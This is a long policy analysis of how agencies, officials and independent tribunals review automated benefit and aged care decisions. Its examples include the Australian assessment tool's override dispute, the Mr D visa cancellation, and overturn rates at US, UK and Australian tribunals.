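An agency that runs the models on its own computers can also train probes on their internal activity. Among the cases on which the models agree, it can then send officials those where the less certain of the two probes is closest to undecided. In a comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, 23% of the claims selected in this way were shared errors, against 10% of all the claims that both probes accepted. Detectors trained on errors from other datasets did worse, so an agency should be wary of buying one trained on different material.

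### Signs that the review repeats the first decision

Near-total agreement between the two models is the easiest warning sign to see, but it has to be compared with the estimated share of refusals that are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, a perfect reviewer would agree with 99% of them. In the earlier example, an audit suggested that about 17,750 of 100,000 refusals were wrong. A second model that flagged only 1,000 of them could catch at most 6% of those mistakes, even if every flag was correct.

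Another sign is that the second model's reasons repeat text from the first decision. The Colorado team measured how much text officials' final questions shared with the software's drafts, and an agency could compare the two models' reasons in the same way. Some overlap may only mean that both quote the same section of the statute. A swap test is more conclusive. The agency gives the second model two copies of one file, identical except that the first decision is a refusal in one and a grant in the other. If the model often agrees with both, it is following the first decision instead of the evidence.

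The agency should also record whether each reversed case contained new documents. If reversals happen only when new documents arrive, the review is helping people whose evidence was missing but not finding misread letters or wrongly applied rules in files that were already complete. A combined reversal rate would hide this, so the agency should publish a separate rate for files with no new documents.

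All three signs are indirect, and the agency can check them by continuing to plant errors after launch. Twenty test files a month, mixed in with the real ones, would give 240 in a year and a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if the second model catches 60% of the errors. The staff who run the test must be able to remove these files before anyone receives a letter or a payment.

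## Review by an official inside the agency

A second model can flag the refusal Ms A received, but in most designs an official then has to decide whether the model is right. Officials also handle the first stage of ordinary appeals in many benefit schemes, which require claimants to ask for an internal review before going to a tribunal. How much an official adds to the software depends on whether they have the authority to change the result, the original documents, enough time to read them, and an employer that does not penalise them for disagreeing with the software.

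### Aged care in Australia: officials without authority

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home first see an assessor, who enters answers about their health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm turns the answers into a classification, which sets the level of funding. The classification depends on what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that complicate their situation. An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision.

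Guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result, according to HelloCare (2025). Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that a new edition of the assessment manual came out on 31 October 2025, the day before the new home care programme began. It let assessors override the result only for short-term services, such as end-of-life care, and for residential care. For ongoing help at home, they had to accept it. According to the department's talking points, the rules under the new Aged Care Act prescribe the criteria for each level, so neither an assessor nor a delegate could choose a different level.

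The department was removing staff's clinical judgement and expected them to ask how it knew the algorithm was right. It planned to answer that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments and that it would monitor the results. Those assessments came from a three-month trial in 2023, and they support less than the answer implies. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data, mainly considered whether they were fit for building a system that would run alongside funding assessments. It did not examine the modelling, and its scope excluded whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most 660 people, completed each of the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them.

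### What happened to the requests for review

People who disagree with their classification have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests in the about seven months since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. This is roughly ten times the earlier monthly rate. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests.

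| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Upheld | 92 | 15% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they are known to have changed or upheld. The true figure could be from 46% to 68%, depending on what happened to the 65 missing cases. More people withdrew their requests than obtained a change. Some of those who withdrew may have received a new assessment instead, and others may have given up.

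Very few people asked for a review. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, expects about half a million assessments this year. At that rate, the 989 requests are roughly one for every 300 assessments, so the overturn rate is weak evidence about everyone else's classification.

Reviewers changed 132 decisions even though assessors could no longer override the algorithm, probably because a reviewer can correct a wrong answer and run the algorithm again. If all the answers are right but the classification is too low, the reviewer presumably faces the same limit as the tribunal in the disability scheme. Liao's figures do not separate these two kinds of complaint. The department should publish figures for each, because only the second kind requires a change in the law.

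A reviewer also needs to know how the answers produce the result, because otherwise it is hard to tell which answers to check. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. The official also acknowledged that the published rules left out the equations for the compounding factors. A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could reproduce a result from that information.

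### The Ombudsman's report and the government's narrower route

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or measure how often people received wrong ones.

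Other official sources don't fill that gap either. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, calls concerns about the missing override well founded. But its evidence that the tool gives inappropriate results consists of media coverage and accounts from people in the sector. The algorithm may still make fewer mistakes than assessors would on their own.

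Letting assessors use the override for ongoing home care would still be worthwhile, partly because it would help to settle that question. The software already prompts assessors who use the override to give a reason. Each use would identify a case in which a trained person who had spoken to the claimant thought the algorithm was wrong. Auditors could then decide a sample of these cases afresh and see whether the assessors or the algorithm were right more often.

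On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The opposition Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored it, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let qualified assessors vary the result, require decision letters to explain how the department had used the tool, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to a new assessment. In August, the Labor government moved to shut down debate on the bill in the House of Representatives, where it has a majority.

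The government's main objection is that a broad discretion would make the system less fair and slow down access to care. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) reports that Labor senator Anita Green made this argument in the Senate. It has some force when places are limited. The Inspector-General counted 100,191 people waiting for an ongoing place at the end of March 2026, and an assessor who moves one person up the queue moves others down. Some assessors would also be more generous than others. But the department could address both problems by comparing assessors' override rates and checking the unusual ones, without barring all assessors from correcting plain mistakes.

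*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister promised a different mechanism on the day the bill passed the Senate. Parliament legislated for that mechanism in October, and it is due to start on 11 January 2027. If an assessor advises that the tool cannot properly assess someone with a complex condition, a delegate in the department will be able to accept the advice and allow what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach" (*Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes*, The Weekly Times, 2026).

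This gives some people a way around the algorithm, which nobody had before, but the assessor can only advise. The route is also for complex conditions, whereas the Ombudsman's test was whether the result was inappropriate, so a person with a common condition may not qualify even if their classification is obviously too low. The department will also need enough delegates. If assessors refer 1% of half a million assessments a year, it will receive 5,000 cases, or about 20 every working day.

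Rae said that the government had accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations and that the department had accepted the others "at least in principle". The department only noted the recommendation on the override. An independent review of how the tool sets classifications and priorities is due to report in the first half of 2027. It would be most useful if it measured how often the tool is wrong, which the Ombudsman did not do.

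### A wrong entry that officials kept trusting

Officials with full authority can repeat the software's mistake if they rely on the same record. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) investigates the case of Mr D, who lived in Australia with his wife and two children. He had applied for a protection visa and held a bridging visa that let him stay and work while he waited for a decision.

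The Department of Home Affairs refused Mr D a protection visa, and he appealed. One division of the tribunal set the refusal aside and sent his application back to the department. Three months later another division, which was dealing with his family's applications, said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's application because the first division had already decided it. The department recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason for it. Its software treated the entry as proof that Mr D had never made a valid appeal and automatically cancelled his bridging visa in October 2023. The Ombudsman found the cancellation unlawful.

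Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new visa, but officials told him to apply again. They refused his first new application, wrongly stating that he had no protection claim awaiting a decision. They refused his second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, which the department itself should have done. When he complained, the department told him that it could not review a decision once made and that he should stop making new complaints about the matter. It granted his third application after the family had been without its only income for more than two months.

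These officials were handling applications and complaints, not a formal internal review, but they had the same opportunity to find the mistake. The department already held the decisive document, the tribunal's decision, and the lawyer had supplied it again, but nobody compared it with the computer entry. Access to source documents is therefore not enough. When a claimant disputes an entry, the official should have to open the document behind it and record what it says. In Ms A's case, that means reading the specialist's letter before confirming that she can walk 50 metres.

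The second refusal also shows the danger of treating an earlier automated decision as a fact about the person. An official who finds an unlawful cancellation needs a way to remove it from the record, or each later application will fail for the same reason. Home Affairs agreed to review how it records tribunal outcomes, why the correction took so long and whether its safeguards were sufficient. It also agreed to apologise to Mr D and tell him how to claim compensation. It had done neither when it restored his visa.

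### Too little time and reasons not to disagree

A reviewer may have the authority and the file but too little time to read it. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that a claims approver in Philadelphia was spending only minutes on each claim. If Ms A's file has 120 pages, a reviewer who reads a page a minute needs two hours to finish it. In five minutes, the reviewer can read only the summary and perhaps the specialist's letter, if someone has marked where it is.

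Agencies can often detect inadequate reviews from their computer logs, which may show when an official opened a case, which documents they viewed and when they approved the decision. A short review can be adequate, since some claims depend on a single date. But if an official regularly confirms refusals based on medical evidence without opening the medical reports, the agency has good reason to have someone else redo a sample of that official's reviews.

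Targets and payments can discourage officials from disagreeing with an automated decision even when they have enough time to review it. In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six American states. Private companies use AI and other software to check requests for certain treatments, such as nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. The software can recommend refusing a request, but only a licensed clinician with relevant training can refuse it.

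Medicare pays the companies a share of the money it saves when they prevent unnecessary care. A clinician who overrules the software and approves a treatment may therefore reduce the company's income. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, and doctors can resubmit a refused request, so the companies have some reason to avoid bad refusals. It would be safer to pay them the same amount per case whatever the result. Failing that, Medicare should have outside clinicians audit a random sample of refusals.

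The Australian aged care department created a milder pressure when it restricted the override. It told assessment organisations that it would regularly monitor their use of the function and raise any use outside the new guidance as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach", but an organisation that depends on a government contract will probably still discourage its staff from using the override, even where the guidance allows it.

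### Do officials defer to the computer?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output when other evidence contradicts it. Experimental evidence for it is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

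The first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, found no sign that people followed the algorithm more than the expert, and neither did the third, with 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, had made them more alert to discrimination.

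These results are reassuring only about whether people show special deference to computers. They compare trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, and people can trust both too much. Ms A still loses her benefit if the official accepts the software's misreading of the specialist's letter, even if the official would have accepted the same misreading from a colleague just as readily.

A 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people notice that a system is faulty. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated, and another was programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory version as the fair one. They were not public officials, but officials who review appeals one at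 a time also have difficulty seeing discrimination, because it shows up as a pattern across many cases. The agency therefore needs to search for patterns centrally.

The Colorado trial involved benefit officials but did not test whether they resisted a wrong recommendation. None of these experiments gave benefit officials a mistaken refusal along with a document that contradicted it. An agency could add such cases to its own trial of officials working with and without the software.

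### The argument that human oversight excuses bad software

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks agencies rely far too much on human review. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise faulty tools, because an agency can point to the official in the process instead of showing that the software works. The official may also take the blame for the software's mistakes.

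The aged care dispute supports the second objection. Rae answered criticism of the tool by saying there had "always been human oversight", because a person carries out every assessment. That person collects the answers but cannot change the result. Entering data does not count as meaningful involvement by the UK data regulator's standard, and the minister's answer is not evidence that the classifications are right.

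Yet the same case also suggests that human review has some value, because removing the override did not make the algorithm more accurate and left people with unusual needs with less protection. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) treats human oversight, transparency and review as essential. As for the first objection, whether an official can detect a mistake depends on the type of mistake. Most people can compare a summary with a letter, but few can tell whether a risk score should have been 62 or 68.

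Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and reject it. This requirement is sensible and compatible with a right to human review. An agency that has to show in advance how many mistakes its officials catch will find it harder to present ineffective review as a safeguard. The remaining risk is delay, because claimants already in a faulty system need somebody who can correct their cases while the evidence is being gathered.

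### How often ordinary internal review changes a decision

Even before agencies used much AI, internal review of disability claims was not especially successful for claimants in either the United States or Britain. American applicants who lose at the first stage can ask for reconsideration, where a different examiner at the same state agency reviews the claim and any new evidence. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, examiners granted about 15% of the claims they reconsidered, and judges granted around half of those that later reached a hearing, according to the Social Security Administration.

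In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions calls the equivalent stage mandatory reconsideration. For Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for working-age adults, officials changed the award in roughly a quarter of reconsiderations in 2024. In 2019 the department began giving officials more time to contact claimants for further evidence, and officials changed awards more often for some years afterwards. The pandemic also altered assessments in that period, so the telephone calls may not fully explain the increase. But the calls address errors that rereading a file cannot correct, such as Ms A's missing letter.

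A low overturn rate can mean that most of the original refusals were right, or that the reviewer repeats the same mistakes by applying the same guidance to the same documents. The difference between overturn rates at reconsideration and at hearings does not settle which is true, because claimants who reach a hearing have often added evidence, found a representative or become more ill, while others have dropped out. A random audit of upheld refusals, like the one for refusals that nobody challenged, can distinguish between the two explanations.

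### Ten states without reconsideration

If internal review changes few decisions, an agency might do better to abolish it. From 1999 the Social Security Administration tried dropping its internal review, called reconsideration, in ten states, so that people whose disability claims were denied could appeal directly to a judge. It brought reconsideration back in stages between 2019 and 2020.

Simple arithmetic shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose that reconsideration takes R months, that it succeeds for a share q of claimants, and that everyone else goes on to wait H months for a hearing. The average wait is then R + (1 − q) × H, compared with H if reconsideration does not exist. The stage therefore shortens the average wait only if:

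R < q × H

If 15% of claimants succeed at reconsideration and the wait for a hearing is 12 months, reconsideration shortens the average wait only if it takes less than 1.8 months. If it takes six months, the 15 successful claimants in every 100 save six months each, while the other 85 lose six months each.

The formula leaves out two effects, one in favour of reconsideration and one against it. Without reconsideration, those 15 claimants also need hearings, so judges have about 18% more cases from this group and everyone may wait longer. But reconsideration also leads some claimants to give up after the second refusal when a judge would have paid them. If 20 of the 85 give up and half of them had good claims, ten people miss out on a benefit while 15 others get theirs sooner. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on how many people give up, which an agency should measure before it adds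 or removes a stage.

The administration did not choose the ten states at random, and in the same trial it also let examiners decide many claims without a medical consultant's approval. A difference between these states and the others could therefore have come from either change, or from differences that already existed.

### Quality review that did not reduce errors

An agency can also have its own staff check decisions that nobody has challenged. The best evidence comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals about American veterans' benefits. David Ames, Cassandra Handan-Nader, Daniel Ho and David Marcus studied its quality review programme in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020). The board's staff selected about 5% of decisions at random and checked them before they went out. If a reviewer found an error, the judge who wrote the decision could correct it.

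Because the selection was random, the team could attribute any difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions to the review. It found no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed against reviewed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and the court above the board overturned both at about the same rate.

Internal records suggested that reviewers let many errors pass because the board also used the programme to measure its own accuracy. The board reported rates above 90%, and recording more errors would have lowered them, so reviewers looked only for clear mistakes. An agency that reviews automated decisions will face the same conflict if the office responsible for the software also reports its accuracy. The agency can avoid this by giving the two tasks to different teams, and by judging reviewers on how many known errors they catch instead of how many decisions they approve.

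## Appeal to an independent tribunal

A claimant who loses on internal review can usually appeal to a tribunal, whose members do not take instructions from the agency on how to decide cases. Because the tribunal decides the claim again, it can correct for a missing letter, a misread sentence or a wrong test without working out which one caused the refusal. Tribunals in the United States, Britain and Australia change more than half of the disability decisions they review. This does not mean that the agencies get more than half of all claims wrong, or that the tribunals are always right.

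### Disability hearings in the United States

A single administrative law judge hears each American case. The Social Security Administration (SSA) employs these judges, but federal law exempts them from performance evaluations, and the agency may not press them to grant or refuse a particular share of claims.

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the hearing. The judge reads the file, including anything the claimant has added since the refusal, and normally questions the claimant. In 85% of decisions between 2007 and 2015, a vocational expert gave evidence about the claimant's past work and the jobs available in the national economy. A medical expert took part in only 12%. Nearly nine in ten claimants had a representative, usually a lawyer.

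The judge considers the claimant's condition up to the date of the new decision. If Ms A has become much sicker since the agency refused her claim, she can win even if the refusal was correct at the time. The judge can grant the benefit in full or in part, or refuse it. A claimant who loses can ask the agency's Appeals Council to replace the judge's decision or send the case back.

### Personal Independence Payment hearings in Britain

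Appeals about Personal Independence Payment (PIP) go to the First-tier Tribunal, where a panel of three usually sits. In the case that led to the Upper Tribunal's decision in *GAH v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), the panel had a judge, a doctor and a third member. The third member of a PIP panel normally has experience of disability.

The panel questions the claimant about everyday tasks, because PIP depends on the points scored for each one. Someone who can walk more than 50 metres but no more than 200 scores 4 points for moving around. Someone who can walk more than 20 metres unaided but no more than 50 scores 8, which is enough for the lower rate of the mobility payment. Ms A could lose that payment if an assessor misreads the specialist's sentence about her walking. The panel can score the claim again and replace the decision, but it can also reduce an award.

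Claimants can submit new evidence about their circumstances when the department made its decision. According to the Upper Tribunal's *RN v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), the panel must consider those circumstances, and later events count only if they help show what those circumstances were. If Ms A could walk 60 metres at the time of the decision but only 30 by the hearing, the panel has to base its decision on the 60 metres. She would need to ask the department for a new decision about the change.

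The claimant's own account is important enough that a panel's decision can be set aside if the panel proceeds without it. In *PD v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), the Upper Tribunal held that a panel had acted unfairly by proceeding without a claimant who had asked to take part.

The Upper Tribunal hears appeals on points of law and often sends the case to a new panel. In *TS v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the judge told the new panel to consider fact and law "entirely afresh" and said that the successful appeal did not imply any particular outcome.

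### How often tribunals change the decision

The latest rates look similar, but they cover different groups of cases.

| Tribunal | Latest overturn rate | Cases included |
|---|---|---|
| US administrative law judges, disability | 57.6%, 12 months to July 2026 | Decisions only, without dismissed cases |
| First-tier Tribunal, PIP | 67%, April to June 2026 | Cases that ended at a hearing |
| Administrative Review Tribunal, Australian disability scheme | 73%, year to June 2025 | All closed cases, apparently including agreements |

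The American figure comes from *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*, which the company Chronicle Legal compiled from the agency's public files. It is close to the 57% for the 2023 fiscal year in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). Both figures exclude dismissals, which happen when a claimant withdraws, dies, misses the deadline or fails to attend. *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), from NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives, gives lower official figures of 45% for 2023 and 51% for 2024. These probably count dismissals as cases the claimant did not win. If 21% of cases were dismissed and claimants won 57% of the rest, they would have won 45% of all cases.

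American hearings have no settlements in the ordinary sense, because the agency doesn't normally send anyone to oppose the claim. The nearest equivalent is a judge's decision to grant a claim on the documents without a hearing, which counts as a win.

In Britain the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can change its decision after the claimant appeals but before the hearing. The appeal then "lapses" and doesn't count towards the 67%. According to *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the department's statistics, 19% of appeals against initial decisions end this way, as do 45% of appeals against reviews of existing awards. If the other 81% of appeals against initial decisions all went to a hearing and 67% of those succeeded, about 73% of the claimants who appealed would get a better decision.

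The tribunal can strike out a case, for example when the claimant does not follow its directions. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the official bulletin that gives the 67%, now counts cases withdrawn or struck out on the hearing day as ending at a hearing. This change probably lowers the overturn rate slightly and makes comparisons with older figures less reliable.

The bulletin's immigration figures show how much a success rate can depend on which appeals are counted. Judges allowed 38% of the immigration and asylum appeals they decided, but they decided only 45% of the appeals that closed, so about 17% of closed appeals succeeded. The tribunal struck out about the same number because the person had not paid the fee.

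Lyons reported that the disability agency's decision changed in 73% of Australian tribunal cases. Many of these changes may have happened without a hearing, because the tribunal can turn an agreement between the agency and the participant into a formal decision. The number of cases is also uncertain. Lyons reported 7,132 new cases in the year to June 2025, whereas *NDIS Insights 2025-26*, from the Justice and Equity Centre, a Sydney legal centre, gives 7,935 applications for the same year.

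### Why tribunals disagree with agencies

A tribunal might reverse a refusal because it has new medical evidence, hears the claimant speak, or reads the same file differently. The overturn rate will also be high if mainly people with strong cases appeal.

Britain has the best data on these explanations. *Personal Independence Payment* (Davies, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the main reason for each PIP decision that a tribunal overturned. The department took the reasons from the tribunals' decision notices.

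| Main reason | 2015 | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 | 2023, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New documents | 9% | 15% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Oral evidence | 67% | 54% | 43% | 26% | 37% |
| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 13% | 18% | 41% | 58% | 56% |
| Other | 10% | 12% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

New documents are now the recorded reason for very few reversals. The department attributes the fall to better decision-making, including more time for officials to contact claimants, but most of the fall came before or during 2019, when officials began to get that extra time. The department also records only one reason per appeal, so if Ms A's panel had a new letter from her specialist and also found her convincing, the letter might not appear in the figures.

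In the United States, new medical evidence probably matters more, because the judge also considers what has happened since the refusal, but the American agency does not publish a comparable list of reasons. *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2022) found that when claimants had a representative from the start, more of them won at the first stage and fewer appealed, but the share who eventually received the benefit did not detectably change. Some people who now win at a hearing could apparently have won at the outset with a better-prepared claim.

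Oral evidence was the main reason for more than a third of the British reversals in 2023. Neither an official nor a second model can find these mistakes by reading the file alone, but an interview at internal review could reveal some of them earlier. Reversals that tribunals attributed to oral evidence fell from 26,200 in 2019 to 11,800 in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted hearings, while those attributed to a different reading of the facts rose slightly. Some panels may have reached the same result on paper that they would previously have explained by what the claimant said, so the boundary between the two categories is not firm.

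In 2023, tribunals most often overturned decisions because they reached a different conclusion on the same facts, which accounted for 17,500 reversals in nine months. This matters to an agency considering second-model review because it suggests that the department could have decided more than half of the overturned cases differently on the evidence it already had. A second model might catch some of them, but only if it assesses the evidence as a tribunal would.

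The last explanation is selection, which clearly plays a part. *Personal Independence Payment* (Timms, 2025), another ministerial answer, covers 3.3 million initial decisions over five years. By the end of 2024, only 4% had gone through a tribunal hearing, and tribunals had overturned 3% of all the initial decisions. Many of the other claimants were presumably satisfied with their award. The 67% overturn rate describes a small group who were dissatisfied, appealed and did not give up.

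Selection also works in the other direction, because the department concedes some of the strongest appeals before the hearing. But selection only affects which claims reach a tribunal. The panel still needs a reason to disagree with the department, and in most of the British reversals the recorded reason was that the panel took a different view of evidence the department already had.

### The same claim before different judges

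Some disagreement depends on which judge hears the case. SSA generally assigns claims to the judges in each area in rotation, which is close to random, so over thousands of cases judges in the same office should see similar claimants. GAO used this to compare judges across about 3.3 million decisions from 2007 to 2015. It also adjusted for claimants' age and impairment, representation, the hearing office, local unemployment and other factors.

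Even after these adjustments, a typical claimant had a 42% chance of success before a judge near the strict end of the range (the 5th percentile) and an 88% chance before one near the generous end (the 95th). The adjustments narrowed the gap only from 55 percentage points to 46. GAO had no measure of how severe each person's impairment was, but the rotation makes it unlikely that some judges consistently received much more serious cases.

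Suppose that these two judges heard the same 100 typical claims, and that each claim had one right answer. One would grant 88 and the other 42, so they would disagree on at least 46. Whenever they disagreed, one of them would be wrong. In general,

first judge's error rate + second judge's error rate ≥ difference between their allowance rates

where the allowance rate is the share of claims that a judge grants. At least one of the two judges would therefore be wrong in 23 or more of the 100 cases. The alternative is that many of these claims have no single right answer, and the law allows a reasonable judge to decide them either way.

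The SSA Office of the Inspector General leans towards the second view. In the 2023 fiscal year, allowance rates ranged from 6% to 95% among judges who had closed more than 200 cases. The office examined the 12 judges with the highest rates and the 12 with the lowest. For most of them, the Appeals Council had found adequate evidence and no serious legal error in more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed. Staff attributed the differences to how judges interpret evidence, and also to access to healthcare and the kinds of work people do in each area.

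Local conditions cannot explain much of the difference between judges in the same office, however. In one office, one judge had an allowance rate of 91% and another had a rate of 21%. The Appeals Council's approval is also limited evidence that both judges were right. The Council asks whether the evidence can support a decision, and it had reviewed as few as two decisions by some of the 24 judges. GAO adds that these checks do not cover cases that claimants never appealed.

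### Whether training and representation reduced the differences

The adjusted gap between strict and generous judges narrowed from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, though GAO could not establish that the change was statistically significant. SSA officials attributed the narrowing to better training, closer monitoring and a quality review that began in 2011 and covered randomly selected decisions to grant benefits. A 2011 fraud case involving a judge and a lawyer also brought more scrutiny from Congress.

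These measures may have made judges stricter without making them more accurate. The average allowance rate fell from 70% in 2008 to 55% in 2015. By the 2023 fiscal year, the number of judges who granted more than 70% of claims had fallen by two-thirds since 2010, but the lowest individual rate had also fallen, from 9% to 6%. Judges who started after 2010, with the newer training and a standard template for decisions, granted fewer claims than those who started in the late 1990s. GAO also found that the agency had spent at least $11 million on five kinds of quality review in 2016 without systematically evaluating whether they worked.

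In the year to July 2026, Chronicle Legal's rates for individual judges still ranged from 8.6% to 98.2%. These figures include judges with as few as 50 decisions, so they are not directly comparable with the inspector general's.

Representation makes a large difference to claimants, but it doesn't explain the gap between judges, since GAO had already controlled for it. Claimants with a representative had 2.9 times the odds of success, which would raise a 40% chance to about 66%. Some of that difference will come from representatives choosing strong cases, because they receive a fee only if the claimant wins. Hoynes and colleagues also found that having a representative from the start led to earlier awards but not detectably more of them, which is a further reason for caution.

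### Tribunal decisions as a standard of truth

An agency can use tribunal rulings as cases with known answers when it tests its software. A tribunal is independent, gives reasons and has often heard the claimant. But it may also have had evidence that the software never received, so a different ruling does not necessarily mean the software made a mistake. For example, an American judge may grant a claim because the claimant's condition has worsened since the software refused it.

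Tribunals also disagree about the law. In 2025 Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal had to decide whether the disability scheme covers a support that a person needs only because of two impairments together, when just one of them qualifies. The Justice and Equity Centre describes five decisions on this. In *Eastham*, the tribunal funded a mobility scooter for a man whose visual impairment qualified and whose physical impairments did not. Two later decisions followed the same approach, while two others, *Sparkes* and *Young*, rejected it. The agency asked the Federal Court to review *Eastham*. Until a court settles such a question, software that applies one rule consistently could match the tribunal in some of these cases and contradict it in others.

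Appeals also give a one-sided sample. People rarely appeal against a decision that gives them too much, so software trained or tested only on appealed cases would learn little about when the agency should refuse a claim.

Tribunal rulings are still worth using in a test if the agency chooses them carefully. The best are those where the tribunal reached a different conclusion on the same documents, because the software had the same chance to get them right. Two other judges could decide each case without knowing the result. If all three agree, the agency has a reasonably reliable answer, and if they don't, the software should refer that kind of case to a person.

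### When software made the first decision

A tribunal that decides a claim afresh doesn't always need to see the software. If the code wrongly requires Ms A's disability to have lasted twelve months already, the tribunal can apply the statute and grant her claim. But it may never discover the fault, because more than a year may have passed since she fell ill by the time an American judge hears the case. She would then pass the software's test too, so the judge would award the benefit and the agency would keep using the faulty code to refuse other people's claims. To prevent this, the agency should have to give the tribunal the rule that the software applied, next to the section of the statute it is supposed to implement.

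If the agency relies on a score as evidence, the tribunal needs to know how the software produced it. The supplier of a benefits model may claim that this information is a trade secret. A tribunal that counts as a court under EU law could then rely on the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case, examine the information itself and decide how much of it the claimant may see.

Access will not help much if nobody at the agency understands the system. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) mentions an American state that claimed its benefits software had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. Such an agency could hand over the entire model and still be unable to tell a judge which rule Ms A had failed. *Goldberg v. Kelly* gave welfare recipients the right to question the witnesses against them, but they can't question a score. The agency should therefore provide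 an official who can explain which facts went in, what the software did with them, and whether correcting the disputed fact would change the result. If no official can do this, the tribunal should give the score no weight and decide from the original documents.

The tribunal should also ask how accurate the system is. Ho and colleagues argue that constitutional due process requires agencies to evaluate such systems, since the *Mathews* test depends partly on the risk of error. They put the error rate of Michigan's fraud software at 93% for the nearly 40,000 people accused through its use. That figure would have been a good reason for a judge to insist that the agency prove the fraud with other evidence, though it could not have established whether a particular claimant was innocent.

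A tribunal's power to depart from a score depends on the score's legal status. Australian disability cases show the difference, although none of them was about software. In *Trapezanidis* and *Kirby*, the agency's pricing policy ruled out funding for specialist housing with a single resident. The tribunal declined to follow the policy because it found that the policy conflicted with the scheme's rules. In another case, the tribunal funded swimming lessons for a child with developmental delay because they would clearly help. The Federal Court overturned that decision because the lessons were not on the legal list of supports.

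When a manual requires officials to follow a score, the score is like the pricing policy, and a tribunal can reject it if it conflicts with the law. If legislation makes the score decisive, as the planned Australian disability budgets will, the tribunal is in the same position as with the swimming lessons. American judges may have less freedom even when the score is only a matter of policy. According to GAO, these judges must follow their agency's policies and procedures, and the agency can seek disciplinary action against a judge who refuses.

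A score can also gain influence if a tribunal uses it to interpret the law. In the Australian scheme, people with an "extreme functional impairment" can qualify for specialist housing. In *Charrington* (2022), the tribunal relied on a dictionary to decide what this meant. In *Allen* (2025), it used a threshold derived from a World Health Organization disability questionnaire. The threshold is easier to apply consistently, but someone just below it may have needs that the questionnaire does not measure. A tribunal can reduce that risk by treating the score as evidence of how serious the impairment is and letting the claimant show what it leaves out.

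Decisions on individual claims may do little to correct a faulty scoring tool, because other members of the tribunal can overlook them. The rulings in *Trapezanidis* and *Kirby* did not discuss several earlier decisions on the same pricing policy. Australia's tribunal has a Guidance and Appeals Panel whose decisions guide later cases. In 2025 the panel ruled on when a household item, such as a smart home security system, is too "standard" for the scheme to fund. A dispute about whether a scoring tool misstates the law would suit that panel, since the same mistake could affect thousands of people.

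## Judicial review, and correcting every case a faulty system decided

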